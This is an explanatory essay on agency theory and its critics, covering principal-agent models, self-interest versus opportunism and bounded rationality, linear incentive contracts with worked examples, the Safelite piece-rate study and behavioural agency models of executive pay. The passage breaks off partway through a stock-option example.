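# Self-Interest in Agency Theory and Its Critics: Opportunism, Bounded Rationality and Honest Incompetence

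## What agency theory is and what it assumes

Agency theory is a body of work in economics and management research about any arrangement in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and bears the result. For example, shareholders delegate to managers, and patients to doctors. Agency theorists study what goes wrong in such arrangements, what it costs, and which contracts reduce the cost. Most assume that the agent pursues his own interest, an assumption critics have attacked since the 1980s.

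If a man retires with savings of £200,000 and asks a financial adviser to invest them, he is the principal and she is the agent. He goes to her because she understands funds, charges and tax better than he does. But she also knows how many hours she spent on his file and what commission each fund would pay her, and he knows neither. Economists call this gap information asymmetry. It also exists in the other direction, because he knows better than she does how he would feel about losing a fifth of the money and whether he means to leave any of it to his children. He may find these things hard to put into words.

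A client has to choose an adviser before signing a contract but cannot check her skill, a problem known as adverse selection. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, described it as the agent misrepresenting her ability. That description is narrower than it needs to be, because an adviser who sincerely overrates herself leaves the client as badly off as one who lies about her record. Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), in a recent review also titled *Agency Theory*, describe the problem more neutrally as hidden information before contracting.

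After the investor signs, he cannot watch the adviser work, and the problem becomes one of moral hazard. She might study forty funds on his behalf or pick one in five minutes. If the portfolio then loses money, he cannot tell whether the market fell or she neglected him. *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1979) describes this as a situation in which one party sees the joint effect of chance and the other's decision, but neither separately.

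Both sides can spend money on the problem. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances ("bonding"), and the "residual loss" that remains after both. Suppose the client pays an accountant £300 a year to look over the portfolio, and the adviser spends £200 a year on insurance that would compensate him if she were negligent. The portfolio still leaves him £900 a year worse off than the best one for him would. The agency costs are £1,400 a year. More checking might shrink the £900, but if another £400 of checking recovered only £250, he would do better to accept the loss.

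Jensen and Meckling derive the residual loss from the premise that both parties maximise their own utility. But their definition refers only to the gap between the agent's decisions and those that would be best for the principal, so it covers honest mistakes as well as selfish choices. They also say that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, and give the writing of their own paper as an example.

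### Where the theory came from

Adam Smith raised this worry in 1776, long before agency theory existed. He wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would never watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. Jensen and Meckling used the passage as the epigraph to their article. In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists such as Kenneth Arrow and Robert Wilson studied the related question of how people with different attitudes to risk should share it.

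Two people at the University of Pennsylvania separately developed an explicit theory of agency. Stephen Ross, a young economist, presented his paper in December 1972 and published it in May 1973. Barry Mitnick, a doctoral student in political science, began writing in the autumn of 1972 and presented his version at a conference in 1973. The fullest account is Mitnick's own *Origin of the Theory of Agency* (2006), and he has a stake in it because he thinks later writers gave him too little credit. But the sociologist Susan Shapiro, whom he quotes, also concluded in a 2005 review that the two theories arose at the same time and apparently independently.

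Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, treated agency as the problem of finding a fee schedule that would lead the agent to act as the principal would like. He thought the problem extended far beyond the firm, to the relation between "the state and the governed". Mitnick was more interested in the institutions that grow up around delegation. He argued that it is never worthwhile to make an agent's behaviour perfect, so societies develop norms and organisations to manage the imperfection. One such norm is the fiduciary norm, the expectation that someone who acts for another will put the other's interests first. His early applications included the relationship between advisers and clients.

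When Ross and Mitnick met in 1973, they discussed what Ross called the "ice cream cone problem", in which an agent has to choose what the principal wants without knowing the principal's preferences. Ross thought this was insoluble as a pure problem of choice unless the agent learned more about those preferences. Mitnick thought that norms and other social sources could provide the missing information. Ross's published model deals with failures caused by selfishness, but the theory's founders already recognized that an entirely willing agent could also fail.

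Jensen and Meckling's 1976 article applied agency theory to the corporation, treating outside investors as principals and the manager as their agent. Mitnick reasonably objects that it is often cited as the origin of the whole theory. The article has clearly been influential, with about 16,000 citations listed on EconPapers, an online index of economics.

### Two branches and one list of assumptions

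Scholars commonly divide agency theory into a mathematical branch, usually called principal-agent theory, and a descriptive branch, often called "positivist agency theory". Researchers in the first branch state their assumptions and deduce the best contract from them. Their results apply in principle to any agent, from a lawyer to a supplier. Researchers in the second look for situations in which the two parties' goals are likely to clash and describe the arrangements that limit the damage. They have written mostly about the owners and managers of large companies, and management scholars draw mainly on their work. Jensen and Meckling drew a similar distinction in 1976. They said that most earlier writers had asked how the parties should design a contract. In their own work they assumed that people had already solved that problem and asked what arrangements would result.

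Eisenhardt's review brought both branches into management research. Her central practical question was whether to pay for behaviour or for outcomes, which for the adviser means an hourly fee or a share of the gains. She also set out the assumptions she thought both branches rest on.

| Assumptions about | Eisenhardt's list | In the adviser's case |
|---|---|---|
| People | Self-interest | She puts her own income and leisure first |
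| People | Bounded rationality | She cannot compare every fund on the market |
| People | Risk aversion | She prefers a steady fee to a share of uncertain gains |
| Organisations | Partly conflicting goals | Both want the portfolio to grow, but only he wants low charges |
| Organisations | Efficiency as the test of a contract | The better contract wastes less of what the two could share |
| Organisations | Information asymmetry | She knows what she did, and he sees only the balance |
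| Information | Information is a commodity | He can pay for a second opinion |

The usual argument for assuming that the agent is risk-averse is that an employee has only one job, while an investor can spread his money over many firms. This fits managers and shareholders, but it fits a retired client and his financial adviser poorly, because the client has one pot of savings and the adviser may have a hundred clients.

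Bounded rationality is the problematic assumption on the list. The term comes from Herbert Simon, who used it for behaviour that is meant to be rational but is constrained by people's limited knowledge, attention and computing power. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*, describes how Simon and his colleagues applied the idea. Their decision maker may have several goals with no common measure, and has to search for options because the full set is not given at the start. The search depends on an aspiration level, a standard of what would be good enough.

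The mathematical branch of agency theory assumes that people never overlook an option or miscalculate. Ross gives both parties utility functions and has each maximise its expected value. In his main case, the principal knows how the agent would respond to every possible fee schedule and chooses the schedule accordingly. Harris and Raviv assume that the two parties agree on the probability of every chance event. The economist Nicolai Foss has complained for years about scholars attributing bounded rationality to agency theory. Foss (2007), in *Agency Theory in Management*, lists this among the common mistakes of management scholars and cites Eisenhardt's article as an example. He points out that contracts in the theory fall short because one party lacks information that the other has, although both reason perfectly well with the information they have.

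Foss is plainly right about the formal models, but Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025) still mistakenly list bounded rationality among their standard assumptions. A likely reason the mistake persists, given by Foss (2012) in *Behavioral Agency Theory*, is that many management scholars probably still first meet the theory in Eisenhardt's "somewhat imprecise" article.

Foss also rejects the division into two branches as "bogus", arguing that the analytical core is the same throughout. Even if it is, the branches describe the agent differently. In the mathematical branch the agent calculates without error, while in management research that follows Eisenhardt the agent has, at least officially, limited powers of reasoning. Jensen and Meckling are closer to the mathematical models than Eisenhardt's list would suggest. They kept the assumption that everyone maximises, and they thought readers had misunderstood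 Simon as denying it. On their reading, a person who settles for a good-enough option is still maximising, once the time and effort of looking further are counted. This account fits an adviser who stops after twenty funds because a twenty-first is not worth another hour, but it fits much less well an adviser who has misunderstood a tax rule and does not know it.

If the client's adviser makes no errors of reasoning, an unsuitable portfolio must come from bad luck, missing information or her incentives, so the client has good reason to look at how he pays her. If she can also make such errors, a better bonus may not fix the main problem. Foss and Stea (2013), in *The Role of Mentalizing for Reward Design and Management in Principal-Agent Relations*, say that agency theory "rests on tenuous cognitive assumptions".

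### Four ideas to keep apart

Agency theory also assumes that the agent is self-interested, but writers on agency use that term, sometimes within one article, for four separate claims: that the agent maximises her utility, that she is selfish, that she is opportunistic, and that she wants something other than what the principal wants. An agent can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the next.

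Someone maximises utility if she ranks her options and takes the one she ranks highest, whatever she cares about. In *The Nature of Man*, Jensen and Meckling (1994) describe a person who cares about "almost everything", including honour, music and the plight of others, and who will trade a little of any one good for enough of another. They reject, as a description of people, the model in which a person wants only money. So an adviser who spends her Saturdays giving free help to people in debt, because she prefers their relief to a day off, may be maximising utility even though she is not selfish.

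A selfish adviser, by contrast, cares about her own income, effort and risk, and about the client's welfare only so far as it affects these. Harris and Raviv model such an agent. Her utility depends only on her share of the payoff, which raises it, and her effort, which lowers it.

Confusingly, Jensen (1994), in *Self-Interest, Altruism, Incentives, & Agency Theory*, uses "self-interest" in the broad sense, which he sees as compatible with altruism. Almost nobody could deny that people are self-interested in this sense, since it means only that they have preferences of their own. But a client who accepts this assumption learns very little about what his adviser will do, and predicting shirking requires the narrower claim.

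Selfish people can be scrupulously honest. An adviser might charge as much as the market will bear, work exactly the hours in her contract, and tell her client about her commission before recommending the fund that pays it. She does nothing for his sake, but she would be opportunistic only if she deceived him or broke a promise. The economist Oliver Williamson coined the term "opportunism" in this sense, and Williamson (1993), in *Opportunism and its Critics*, defines it as "self-interest seeking with guile". He remarks there that scholars increasingly accept bounded rationality but disagree about opportunism. Guile matters because, as Klein (2006) explains in *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?*, nobody can count on a promise without some safeguard behind it where people are opportunistic. Hodgson quotes Williamson as saying that agents need not all be opportunistic "in identical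 degree".

Moral hazard does not require opportunism either, and Foss lists confusing the two as another common mistake. Suppose the client pays a flat annual fee, the contract doesn't mention hours, and both parties foresee that the adviser will spend very few on him. The client has a moral hazard problem even though nobody has lied to him. Ross's agent is like this adviser, because the principal can predict exactly what she will do. Eisenhardt blurs the distinction by describing moral hazard as the agent's failure to put in the agreed effort, which is already a broken promise.

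Goal conflict, finally, concerns two people and a particular decision, while the other three claims describe one person's character or way of choosing. Suppose an adviser would lie to her client whenever she gained by it, but her only reward is a fixed share of the final value of his portfolio, choosing well takes her no effort, and neither of them minds risk. The investment that is best for her is then also best for him, so she has no reason to lie about it. Ross proved a more general version: when the fee schedule gives both parties identical attitudes towards risky payoffs, the agent always chooses the act that the principal most wants. Harris and Raviv point out that his result depends on agents who do not mind effort, and they added the separate assumption that agents dislike it.

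Goals can also conflict when nobody is selfish. Jensen defines a "perfect agent" as someone who ignores her own preferences and decides only by another person's, and he says even Mother Teresa was not one. She wanted to help the poor of Calcutta and would not have devoted herself to whatever goals an employer chose. Similarly, an adviser who is fond of her client's grandchildren might steer him towards a cautious portfolio that will leave them something, when he would rather spend the money on travel. She gains nothing and hides nothing from him, but he still does not get what he asked for. Jensen concludes that more altruism would not abolish agency problems. The example supports him, but it gives no reason to expect unselfish agents to shirk or deceive.

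Eisenhardt says that without goal conflict, the agent will behave as the principal would like, whether or not anyone is monitoring. This follows only if the agent knows what the principal would like and is able to do it. Eisenhardt also lists bounded rationality among the theory's assumptions, and a boundedly rational agent may fail on either count. Jensen moved partway towards this view in 1994, when he said that agency costs come not only from conflicts of interest but also from people's habit of acting against their own interests, as when soldiers fail to dig foxholes that might save their lives.

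Four views of the agent have grown out of these disagreements. Defenders of the standard theory assume that agents are self-interested and capable, and rely on contracts, monitoring and pay to keep agency costs down. Reformers keep the framework but want more varied assumptions. In *Has Agency Theory Run its Course?*, for example, Cuevas-Rodríguez, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman (2012) question the theory's assumptions about conflicts of interest, risk, and the internal mechanisms meant to reduce agency costs. Stewardship theorists hold that some managers identify with their organisation and serve it best when their principals trust them. In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) assumes that agents are honest and dutiful, and attributes agency problems to "honest incompetence", meaning agents' limited ability to carry out objectives and principals' limited ability to state them. Hendry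 reports that, with one exception, these assumptions lead to essentially the same predictions as the standard theory.

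## The case for assuming self-interest

Defenders of the standard theory can start from the claim that a person who decides on someone else's behalf usually bears only part of the cost and will decide differently because of it. This doesn't require them to show that people are greedy. Jensen and Meckling considered a man who owns all of a firm and runs it himself. Even he will not maximise its profit, because he also enjoys a pleasant office, friendly staff and perhaps "a larger than optimal computer to play with". But he pays for these comforts in full, so he buys only those worth the money to him.

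If a manager who owns the whole firm sells 5 per cent of the shares, a carpet that costs the firm £10,000 costs him only £9,500. Without any change in his character, he will now buy the carpet if he values it at £9,700, although he would have refused when he owned everything. If he sells 40 per cent, the same carpet costs him £6,000. Jensen and Meckling thought that such spending was probably not the main loss. As the manager's stake falls, he also has less reason to take on the effort and anxiety of looking for new ventures or learning about new technology, and the firm may end up worth much less than it could be.

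The owner bears this loss himself, because buyers expect it and pay less for their shares. Suppose the firm would be worth £1,000,000 if he went on behaving like a sole owner, but everyone expects it to be worth £950,000 once he has sold 40 per cent. The buyers will pay £380,000 for their shares, 40 per cent of the lower figure. His remaining 60 per cent is worth £570,000, so he has £950,000 in all, and the whole £50,000 has come out of his own wealth. He gets some of it back in comforts, but buyers would pay him more if he could convince them that he would keep behaving like a sole owner. He therefore has a selfish reason to hire an auditor or accept limits on his spending.

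Jensen later argued that the central proposition of agency theory is that self-interested people gain by reducing their conflicts, because they can share what they save. He did not consider the theory's main message to be that people are self-interested or that their interests conflict. Adam Smith had expected joint-stock companies without a monopoly to survive only in routine businesses, such as banking, insurance, canals and water supply, where owners could easily monitor the managers. Smith was wrong, according to Jensen, because people later devised better ways of governing companies. That may well be right, but corporations may also have succeeded because many directors were more conscientious than Smith feared.

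The argument is weakest where buyers do not foresee the problem. Jensen and Meckling assume they do, at least on average, which is reasonable for professional investors. But a retired client who has never heard of commissions will not ask for a lower fee to offset them. He bears the loss himself, and his adviser has no selfish reason to offer him any safeguard.

### Generous people with priorities of their own

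Jensen's 1994 article replied to Michael Brennan, who had attacked the use of incentives in executive pay. Brennan also feared that teaching students to equate rationality with self-interest would make the agency models come true, "at the cost of producing a society that will not function".

Jensen accepted most of Brennan's evidence that people are often generous, but replied that generous people, like Mother Teresa, are still not perfect agents. Greater devotion can make a disagreement worse, as when a nurse who believes in caring for the dying runs a clinic whose trustees want to vaccinate children.

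Jensen also denied that an organisation could do without incentives. A manager on a flat salary who closes a failing plant faces the anger of his colleagues and the town, and gains nothing by it. So he has an incentive to keep the plant open, even though nobody designed that incentive. Jensen argued that paying such a manager by results is necessary "precisely because people are motivated by things other than money". He did not think money was always the best tool, partly because the right measure of performance is sometimes hard to specify.

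Jensen said that Brennan's fear about students deserved careful research but did not match his experience in twenty years of teaching. Some people have since claimed that Jensen recanted. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, questions that claim and describes Jensen's work on agency as the cornerstone of modern corporate finance.

Even if altruism never removes all conflict, a principal drawing up a contract needs to know how much remains, and she cannot learn that from the argument about perfect agents.

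### The linear model

Economists usually study the strength of incentives with a model in which pay rises linearly with output. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) uses Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's version as its benchmark, which can be written with only a few symbols.

Suppose a woman owns a shop and hires a man to manage it. He chooses a level of effort, e. The shop's takings are e plus random noise, which averages zero and has variance s. She sees the takings but not the effort, and pays him a fixed sum F plus a share b of the takings. Effort costs him ce²/2, so each extra unit is more of a burden than the last. He also dislikes uncertain pay. His share of the noise has variance b²s, and he would give up rb²s/2 of his average pay to be rid of it, where r measures his aversion to risk. Economists call this amount the risk premium. The job is therefore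 worth the following to him:

F + be − ce²/2 − rb²s/2

An extra unit of effort earns him b and costs him ce. He works until the two are equal, which gives **e = b/c**.

The owner does not mind risk. She can adjust F until he is just willing to take the job, so the best contract for her is the one that creates the largest surplus for the two of them together. (Foss complains that critics accuse agency theory of taking the principal's side, when it is about joint value.) The surplus is the expected takings less the cost of effort and the risk premium:

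e − ce²/2 − rb²s/2

When she raises b a little, the extra effort adds (1 − b)/c to the surplus and the extra risk takes away rbs. At the best share these are equal, so b = 1/(1 + rcs).

With r = 2 and c = s = 1, the best bonus share is 1/3. The manager's effort is also 1/3, and the surplus is 1/3 − 1/18 − 1/9 = 1/6. If the owner could observe effort, she would pay him a flat wage for supplying e = 1. He would bear no risk, and the surplus would be 1/2. Moral hazard thus reduces the surplus by two thirds. Giving him all the takings would also lead him to supply e = 1, but the risk premium would be 1 and the surplus −1/2.

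The manager's selfishness produces this loss only if he also dislikes risk. If he did not mind risk, r would be zero and the best share would be 1. He could then pay the owner a fixed rent, keep all the takings and work exactly as hard as he should.

### A manager who cares about the owner

Now suppose that the manager also cares about how the owner does. He puts weight a on her expected payoff, which is (1 − b)e − F. With c = 1, an extra unit of effort earns him b in pay and is worth a further a(1 − b) to him because of what it earns her. He therefore chooses

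**e = a + (1 − a)b**

The manager is selfish, as before, when a = 0, but when a = 1 he values her money as much as his own and gives full effort (e = 1) without a bonus.

The interesting cases lie in between. A small rise in b now increases effort by only 1 − a, and each extra unit of effort adds only (1 − a)(1 − b) to the surplus, because he is already working fairly hard. The best share is the one at which (1 − a)²(1 − b) equals rsb. At a = 1/2, with r = 2 and s = 1 as before, that gives b = 1/9. His effort is 5/9 and the surplus is 7/18, or about 0.39. (This leaves out any pleasure he takes in her success, so the figure is comparable with the earlier ones.)

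| Contract | Surplus with a selfish manager (a = 0) | Surplus with a half-altruistic manager (a = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0.375 |
| Bonus share of 1/9 | 0.093 | 0.389 |
| Bonus share of 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Effort observed, flat wage | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Jensen can point out that the surplus with the kinder manager is still below 0.5 and that a small bonus still helps. His critics can reply that the loss and the best bonus share have both fallen by two thirds. Even the best bonus now adds only 0.014 to the surplus, so a scheme that cost more than that to run would not be worthwhile. If the owner gave the kinder manager the bonus that suits a selfish one, their combined surplus would be lower than with no bonus.

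The weight a measures a manager's concern for the owner in particular, so a manager who volunteers at a food bank every Sunday might still have a = 0 at work. His kindness to others is therefore not a good enough reason to cut his bonus.

### Windscreens at Safelite

The best-known evidence that pay changes effort comes from Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. Lazear (2000) found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* that output per worker rose by 44 per cent when the company switched from hourly wages to piece rates, and that profits rose too. An earlier paper with the same title (Lazear, 1996) describes the change in detail.

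Until January 1994, Safelite paid its installers by the hour. Over the next year and a half it moved them in stages to about $20 for each piece of glass installed, with a guarantee of roughly $11 an hour for anyone who earned less from piece rates. The company's computers recorded each person's output under both systems, so Lazear could compare the same installers' output before and after the change. His data cover 3,707 people over 19 months.

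After allowing for the month and year, Lazear found that output was about 43 per cent higher under piece rates (a difference of 0.36 in logarithms). When he compared each worker only with himself, the rise was about 22 per cent (0.20 in logarithms), which is the incentive effect. The rest came mostly from changes in who worked there, because the most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the others. A given worker's pay rose by about 10 per cent, so workers and company shared the gain.

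Lazear considered some obvious objections. Any change might have produced a brief burst of effort, but the gain grew over the following year. Part of that growth may reflect weaker workers leaving. Installers might also have rushed and done poor work, but Safelite made anyone who broke a windscreen pay for the replacement and fit it in his own time. A third difficulty is common to most research on the subject. IZA World of Labor's *Performance-related pay and productivity* explains that firms usually bring in performance pay along with other management changes, which makes their effects hard to separate. Safelite had new managers too, but it switched its installers over gradually, so Lazear could allow for changes that affected everyone at the same time.

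I find the incentive effect convincing for this firm, but the selection effect may not hold elsewhere. In *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack randomly varied piece rates for casual workers in rural Malawi. Higher rates increased output there too, but they did not attract more productive workers. Among men, the average recruit at higher rates was less productive.

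Lazear wrote that his data "unambiguously refuted" claims that money incentives may reduce output. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one company with an easily counted product and a penalty for bad work. Elsewhere in the paper he says more carefully that the evidence implies that the method of pay matters, "not that piece rates are good". Firms that find output expensive to measure may do better with hourly wages.

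The study is also weaker evidence of selfishness than it might seem. In the model above, the half-altruistic manager works harder when his bonus goes up, just as the selfish one does. An installer who wished Safelite well could also have worked harder under the new scheme. Effort wasn't really hidden either, since the company could already count the windows. Lazear's explanation for the low output under hourly pay is that the firm had to set one minimum standard for everybody. That standard was too demanding for the weakest installers and too lax for the best, who had no reason to exceed it.

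### Does pay fall as risk rises?

The linear model makes a sharper prediction about risk. Since b = 1/(1 + rcs), the bonus share b should fall as the variance of output, s, rises. With r = 2 and c = 1, b should be 2/3 when s is 1/4, 1/3 when s is 1, and 1/9 when s is 4.

Prendergast gathered the studies that had tested this and found little support for it. Of the eleven studies of executives, three found the predicted fall, three found a rise and five found neither. The results from other occupations were worse for the theory. In all three studies of sharecropping, farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were more variable. Franchising is a similar test, because a franchisee has much more at stake in the profits than a salaried manager does. Three of five studies found more franchising in riskier settings, and the other two found no relationship. Prendergast does mention one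 result that favours the usual account, Ackerberg and Botticini's finding that wealthier farmers, who can better afford a bad year, were more likely to rent their land outright than to share the crop.

Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also affects who makes the decisions. A construction company might have one project in Canada and another in Armenia. It knows Canada well, so headquarters tells the project manager there what to do, checks that he does it, and pays him a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it doesn't know which suppliers to use or which problems to tackle first. It leaves these decisions to the local manager and ties his pay to the project's profits, because it has no other good way to judge him. The linear model predicts the opposite, since profits are a noisier measure of the manager's work in Armenia.

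In the formal version, an agent can work on one of several tasks. He knows which is the most valuable, but the principal does not. He also slightly prefers one for his own reasons. If the principal pays only for effort and lets him choose, he will pick his favourite. She can therefore either assign a task and monitor his effort, or let him choose and pay him for output, which costs more to measure.

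Suppose two tasks look equally good to the principal, and their values are independent and normally distributed with the same average and a standard deviation of £10,000. The better task is then worth about £5,600 more on average than one she picks blindly. If measuring output costs £3,000 more than watching effort, she should let the agent choose and pay for results. If the standard deviation is only £4,000, choosing well is worth about £2,300, so she should assign the task. (These figures leave out the agent's own small preference.) Performance pay therefore becomes more common as uncertainty grows, and Prendergast gets this result with agents who do not mind risk.

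This account is plausible, but it does not establish that risk is unimportant. Prendergast says only that delegation may outweigh the cost of risk, and expects this mainly where output is easy to measure well, as in farming and franchising. If the Armenian manager could easily falsify his accounts, the old prediction might hold.

The explanation also depends more on selfishness than the linear model does. Prendergast assumes that the agent's private preference among tasks is small. If he cared even slightly about the principal, that concern would usually outweigh this preference, and he would choose the valuable task without being paid for results. The principal could then pay him for his effort and let him choose the task. So the explanation reconciles self-interest with some awkward evidence only if the agent is almost wholly indifferent to the principal.

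A laboratory experiment by Corgnet and Hernán-González, *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, gives the theory partial support. Principals set pay for agents in a simulated workplace. When the link between effort and output was noisier, the principals raised fixed pay and cut performance pay, as the linear model implies. But the agents then produced substantially more, although e = b/c implies that weaker incentives should have led them to produce less.

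### A simplification or a precaution?

A defender can admit that self-interest describes many people inaccurately and still want to assume it. One reason is that every theory simplifies and should be judged by how good its predictions are. Jensen took roughly this view when he wrote that a theory's usefulness depends on its ability to describe the world.

On that test the record is mixed. Safelite's installers responded to pay in the direction that economists expected, while the prediction about risk has mostly failed outside the laboratory. Neither result is strong evidence for or against selfishness, because the first would also hold for a partly altruistic agent and the second depends on how people feel about risk. Lazear (2018) observes in *Compensation and Incentives in the Workplace* that the overwhelming majority of workers would not do their jobs without pay. That isn't strong evidence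 of selfishness either, because the half-altruistic manager also needs a wage, even if he doesn't need much of a bonus.

We could tell the two managers apart by how hard they work when extra effort earns them nothing. In the model, the selfish one does nothing without a bonus and the half-altruistic one supplies half of the full effort. Safelite's installers fitted about 2.7 pieces of glass a day on hourly wages, but Lazear assumes that the company would dismiss anyone who fell persistently below its standard, so we can't tell how much of this output was goodwill. Hendry also argues that honest but fallible agents would lead to nearly the same predictions. If he is right, accurate predictions can't show that agents are selfish.

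The other reason for the assumption is caution. Heath (2009), in *The Uses and Abuses of Agency Theory*, recommends using the theory as a diagnostic tool to find where firms and markets would break down if people had no moral restraint. Using it this way does not require believing that people actually lack such restraint. An auditor, for example, can ask how much a dishonest cashier could steal from a shop without suspecting the current cashier.

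But once the auditor has found the weak point, the owner has to decide how much to spend on guarding it, which depends on how likely theft is. The table above gives a rough sense of the stakes for bonuses. Suppose the shop owner can't tell which kind of manager she has hired. If she offers a share of 1/3 and he turns out to be half-altruistic, they lose 0.056 compared with the best contract for him. If she offers 1/9 and he turns out to be selfish, they lose 0.074. Trusting a selfish manager is therefore the worse mistake here, though not by much. If these are the only two contracts available, she should offer the larger bonus when she thinks the chance that he is selfish is above 3/7.

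She does not have to choose between the two, however. At even odds the best share is 5/21, or about 0.24, well below what she would offer if she assumed that he was selfish. Caution justifies allowing for the possibility that he is selfish, but not treating it as certain. The calculation also treats the manager's goodwill as fixed. If being put on a bonus made him care less about her, the larger bonus would cost her more than these figures suggest.

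## The case for more flexible assumptions about behaviour

Most of the reformers who want to keep agency theory but change its picture of the agent study the pay of chief executives.

Two findings about that pay added to their doubts, and one came from Jensen himself. *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a chief executive's wealth rose or fell by $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost. The estimate covers pay, options, shareholdings and the chance of dismissal. Shareholdings contributed most to this figure, but most chief executives owned only a trivial fraction of their companies, and that fraction had shrunk over fifty years. *CEO Incentives* (1990), also by Jensen and Murphy, noted that chief executives' pay varied no more than that of hourly and salaried employees.

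At that rate, an extravagance that costs shareholders $10,000 costs the chief executive $32.50. In the linear model, a share that small would be best only if rcs were about 307, and in the shop it was 2. Jensen and Murphy suggested that political pressure inside and outside the company kept boards from tying pay more closely to results; they did not blame the theory's assumptions about the agent.

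A small share of a very large sum can still matter to the person who holds it. If a company worth $10 billion lost a tenth of its value, a chief executive with a 0.325% share would lose $3.25 million. She would have good reason to avoid such a loss, but almost no reason to give up the company jet, because her share of its cost would be so small.

The other finding comes from *How much does performance matter?*, a meta-analysis in which Tosi and colleagues (2000) pooled the results of many earlier studies. They found that firm size accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variance in chief executives' total pay, and performance for less than 5 per cent. In *CEO pay is indeed decoupled from CEO performance*, Aguinis, Gomez-Mejia and colleagues later treated the weak link between pay and performance as established and asked what causes it.

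But performance can explain little of the variance in pay and still give each executive a strong incentive. Suppose that half of all companies are large and pay their chief executives $10 million on average, and the other half are small and pay $2 million. Every company pays $900,000 more than its average in a good year and $900,000 less in a bad one. Performance then accounts for under 5 per cent of the variance, because the rest comes from differences in company size. Yet the head of a small company earns $2.9 million in a good year and $1.1 million in a bad one.

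Both findings also concern the contracts that boards wrote. A board can write a poor contract for an executive who fits the standard theory perfectly, so we can't learn much about her motives from either finding. The reformers have turned mainly to psychology for evidence about motives.

Cuevas-Rodríguez and colleagues gathered the results in 2012 under the three assumptions they question. They look for circumstances in which agents are honest and loyal, where the standard theory assumes a conflict of interest. They replace the assumption of a fixed dislike of risk with attitudes to risk that depend on the situation. They also think that satisfaction in the work, identification with the organisation and a sense of obligation may sometimes restrain an agent better than incentive pay. They searched management journals for articles that combined agency theory with something else, and they call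 the survey illustrative.

### How far interests conflict

According to Cuevas-Rodríguez and colleagues, the standard theory assumes that "opportunism will prevail in spite of incentives and supervision". This is unfair to the theory, because the selfish shop manager never lies to the owner and works harder when she raises his bonus. Their better point is that the amount of conflict varies, and that a theory should specify what it varies with.

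Bosse and Phillips (2016), in *Agency theory and bounded self-interest*, change only one of the theory's assumptions, so that people pursue their own interest only while others treat them fairly. Someone who thinks she has been treated fairly reciprocates, and someone who feels wronged may take revenge even if it leaves her worse off. On this account, the effect of a pay scheme on behaviour depends partly on how fair the agent thinks it is. An earlier article, *Stakeholders, reciprocity, and firm performance* (Bosse, Phillips and Harrison, 2009), cites research from several disciplines to support the claim that most people behave this way.

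In the model of the shop, the manager put weight a on the owner's payoff and chose effort e = a + (1 − a)b, where a was a fixed part of his character. Suppose instead that a depends on how he thinks the owner has treated him, and that she offers him a bonus share of b = 1/3.

| How the manager sees the offer | Weight on her payoff (a) | Effort | Combined surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
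| Neither fair nor unfair | 0 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| Insulting | −1/2 | 0 | −0.11 |

In the last row he takes some pleasure in her losses, which exactly cancels the attraction of the bonus. The same scheme can therefore work well in one firm and badly in another. Bosse and Phillips hope to explain some of the extreme results in earlier research this way, but almost any result will fit this explanation unless someone measures what the agents considered fair.

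Fairness can also mean something less helpful to shareholders. Pepper, Gosling and Gore (2015), in *Fairness, envy, guilt and greed*, studied the preferences of senior executives with an amended version of a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In the original, a person who earns x while someone comparable earns a larger amount, y, values her pay at only

x − α(y − x)

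where α measures how much she minds being behind. (A similar term, usually with a smaller weight, covers her discomfort at being ahead.) Suppose that α is 1/2 and that she earns $2 million while the head of a rival company earns $3 million. Her pay is worth $1.5 million to her. If the rival gets a rise of $100,000, she feels $50,000 worse off, although her own pay has not changed.

An executive like this cares about fairness but not about shareholders. She may be more expensive to satisfy than a purely selfish one, since her board has to match what other boards pay. So adding fairness to the theory does not always reduce the conflict of interest.

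Some chief executives work harder than others, although management scholars often argue that people who reach the top have long been used to hard work. *Behavioural Agency and Firm Productivity* (Zolotoy, O'Sullivan and Martin, 2022) cites a study by Biggerstaff and colleagues that used golf as a sign of low effort. Companies whose chief executives played more golf tended to perform worse. The golf may not have been the cause, since a chief executive who has lost interest in a failing company might also play more.

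### Losses, gains and stock options

Boards grant stock options partly to encourage managers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. An option gives a manager the right to buy a share in the future at an exercise price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. She gains the difference if the share price rises and need not buy if it falls, so the option seems to reward risk-taking without punishing failure.

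Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia (1998) argued in *A behavioral agency model of managerial risk taking* that options can have the opposite effect. They drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under uncertainty. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). People protect what they think they already have, but they often gamble to escape a likely loss.

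In the model, an executive first forms an idea of what she already owns, including income she relies on, such as her salary, and usually some of the profit she could make by exercising her options today. This wealth is now something she can lose, which Wiseman and Gomez-Mejia call risk bearing. When she considers a new strategy, she compares its possible results with her reference point. The more wealth the strategy endangers, the more cautious she becomes. But if she is already below the reference point, perhaps because the company is missing the targets in her contract, she becomes more willing to take risks.

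Suppose a chief executive holds 250,000 options with an exercise price of $20, and the shares now trade at $30. Exercising them today would bring her $2.5 million, and she already thinks of that money as hers. A new project is equally likely to raise the share price to $36 or lower it to $26. On average the price rises by $1, so shareholders with many other investments want her to go ahead. She would gain $1.5 million or lose $1 million.

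Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that people typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. With that weight, the project is worth the following to her, in millions of dollars:

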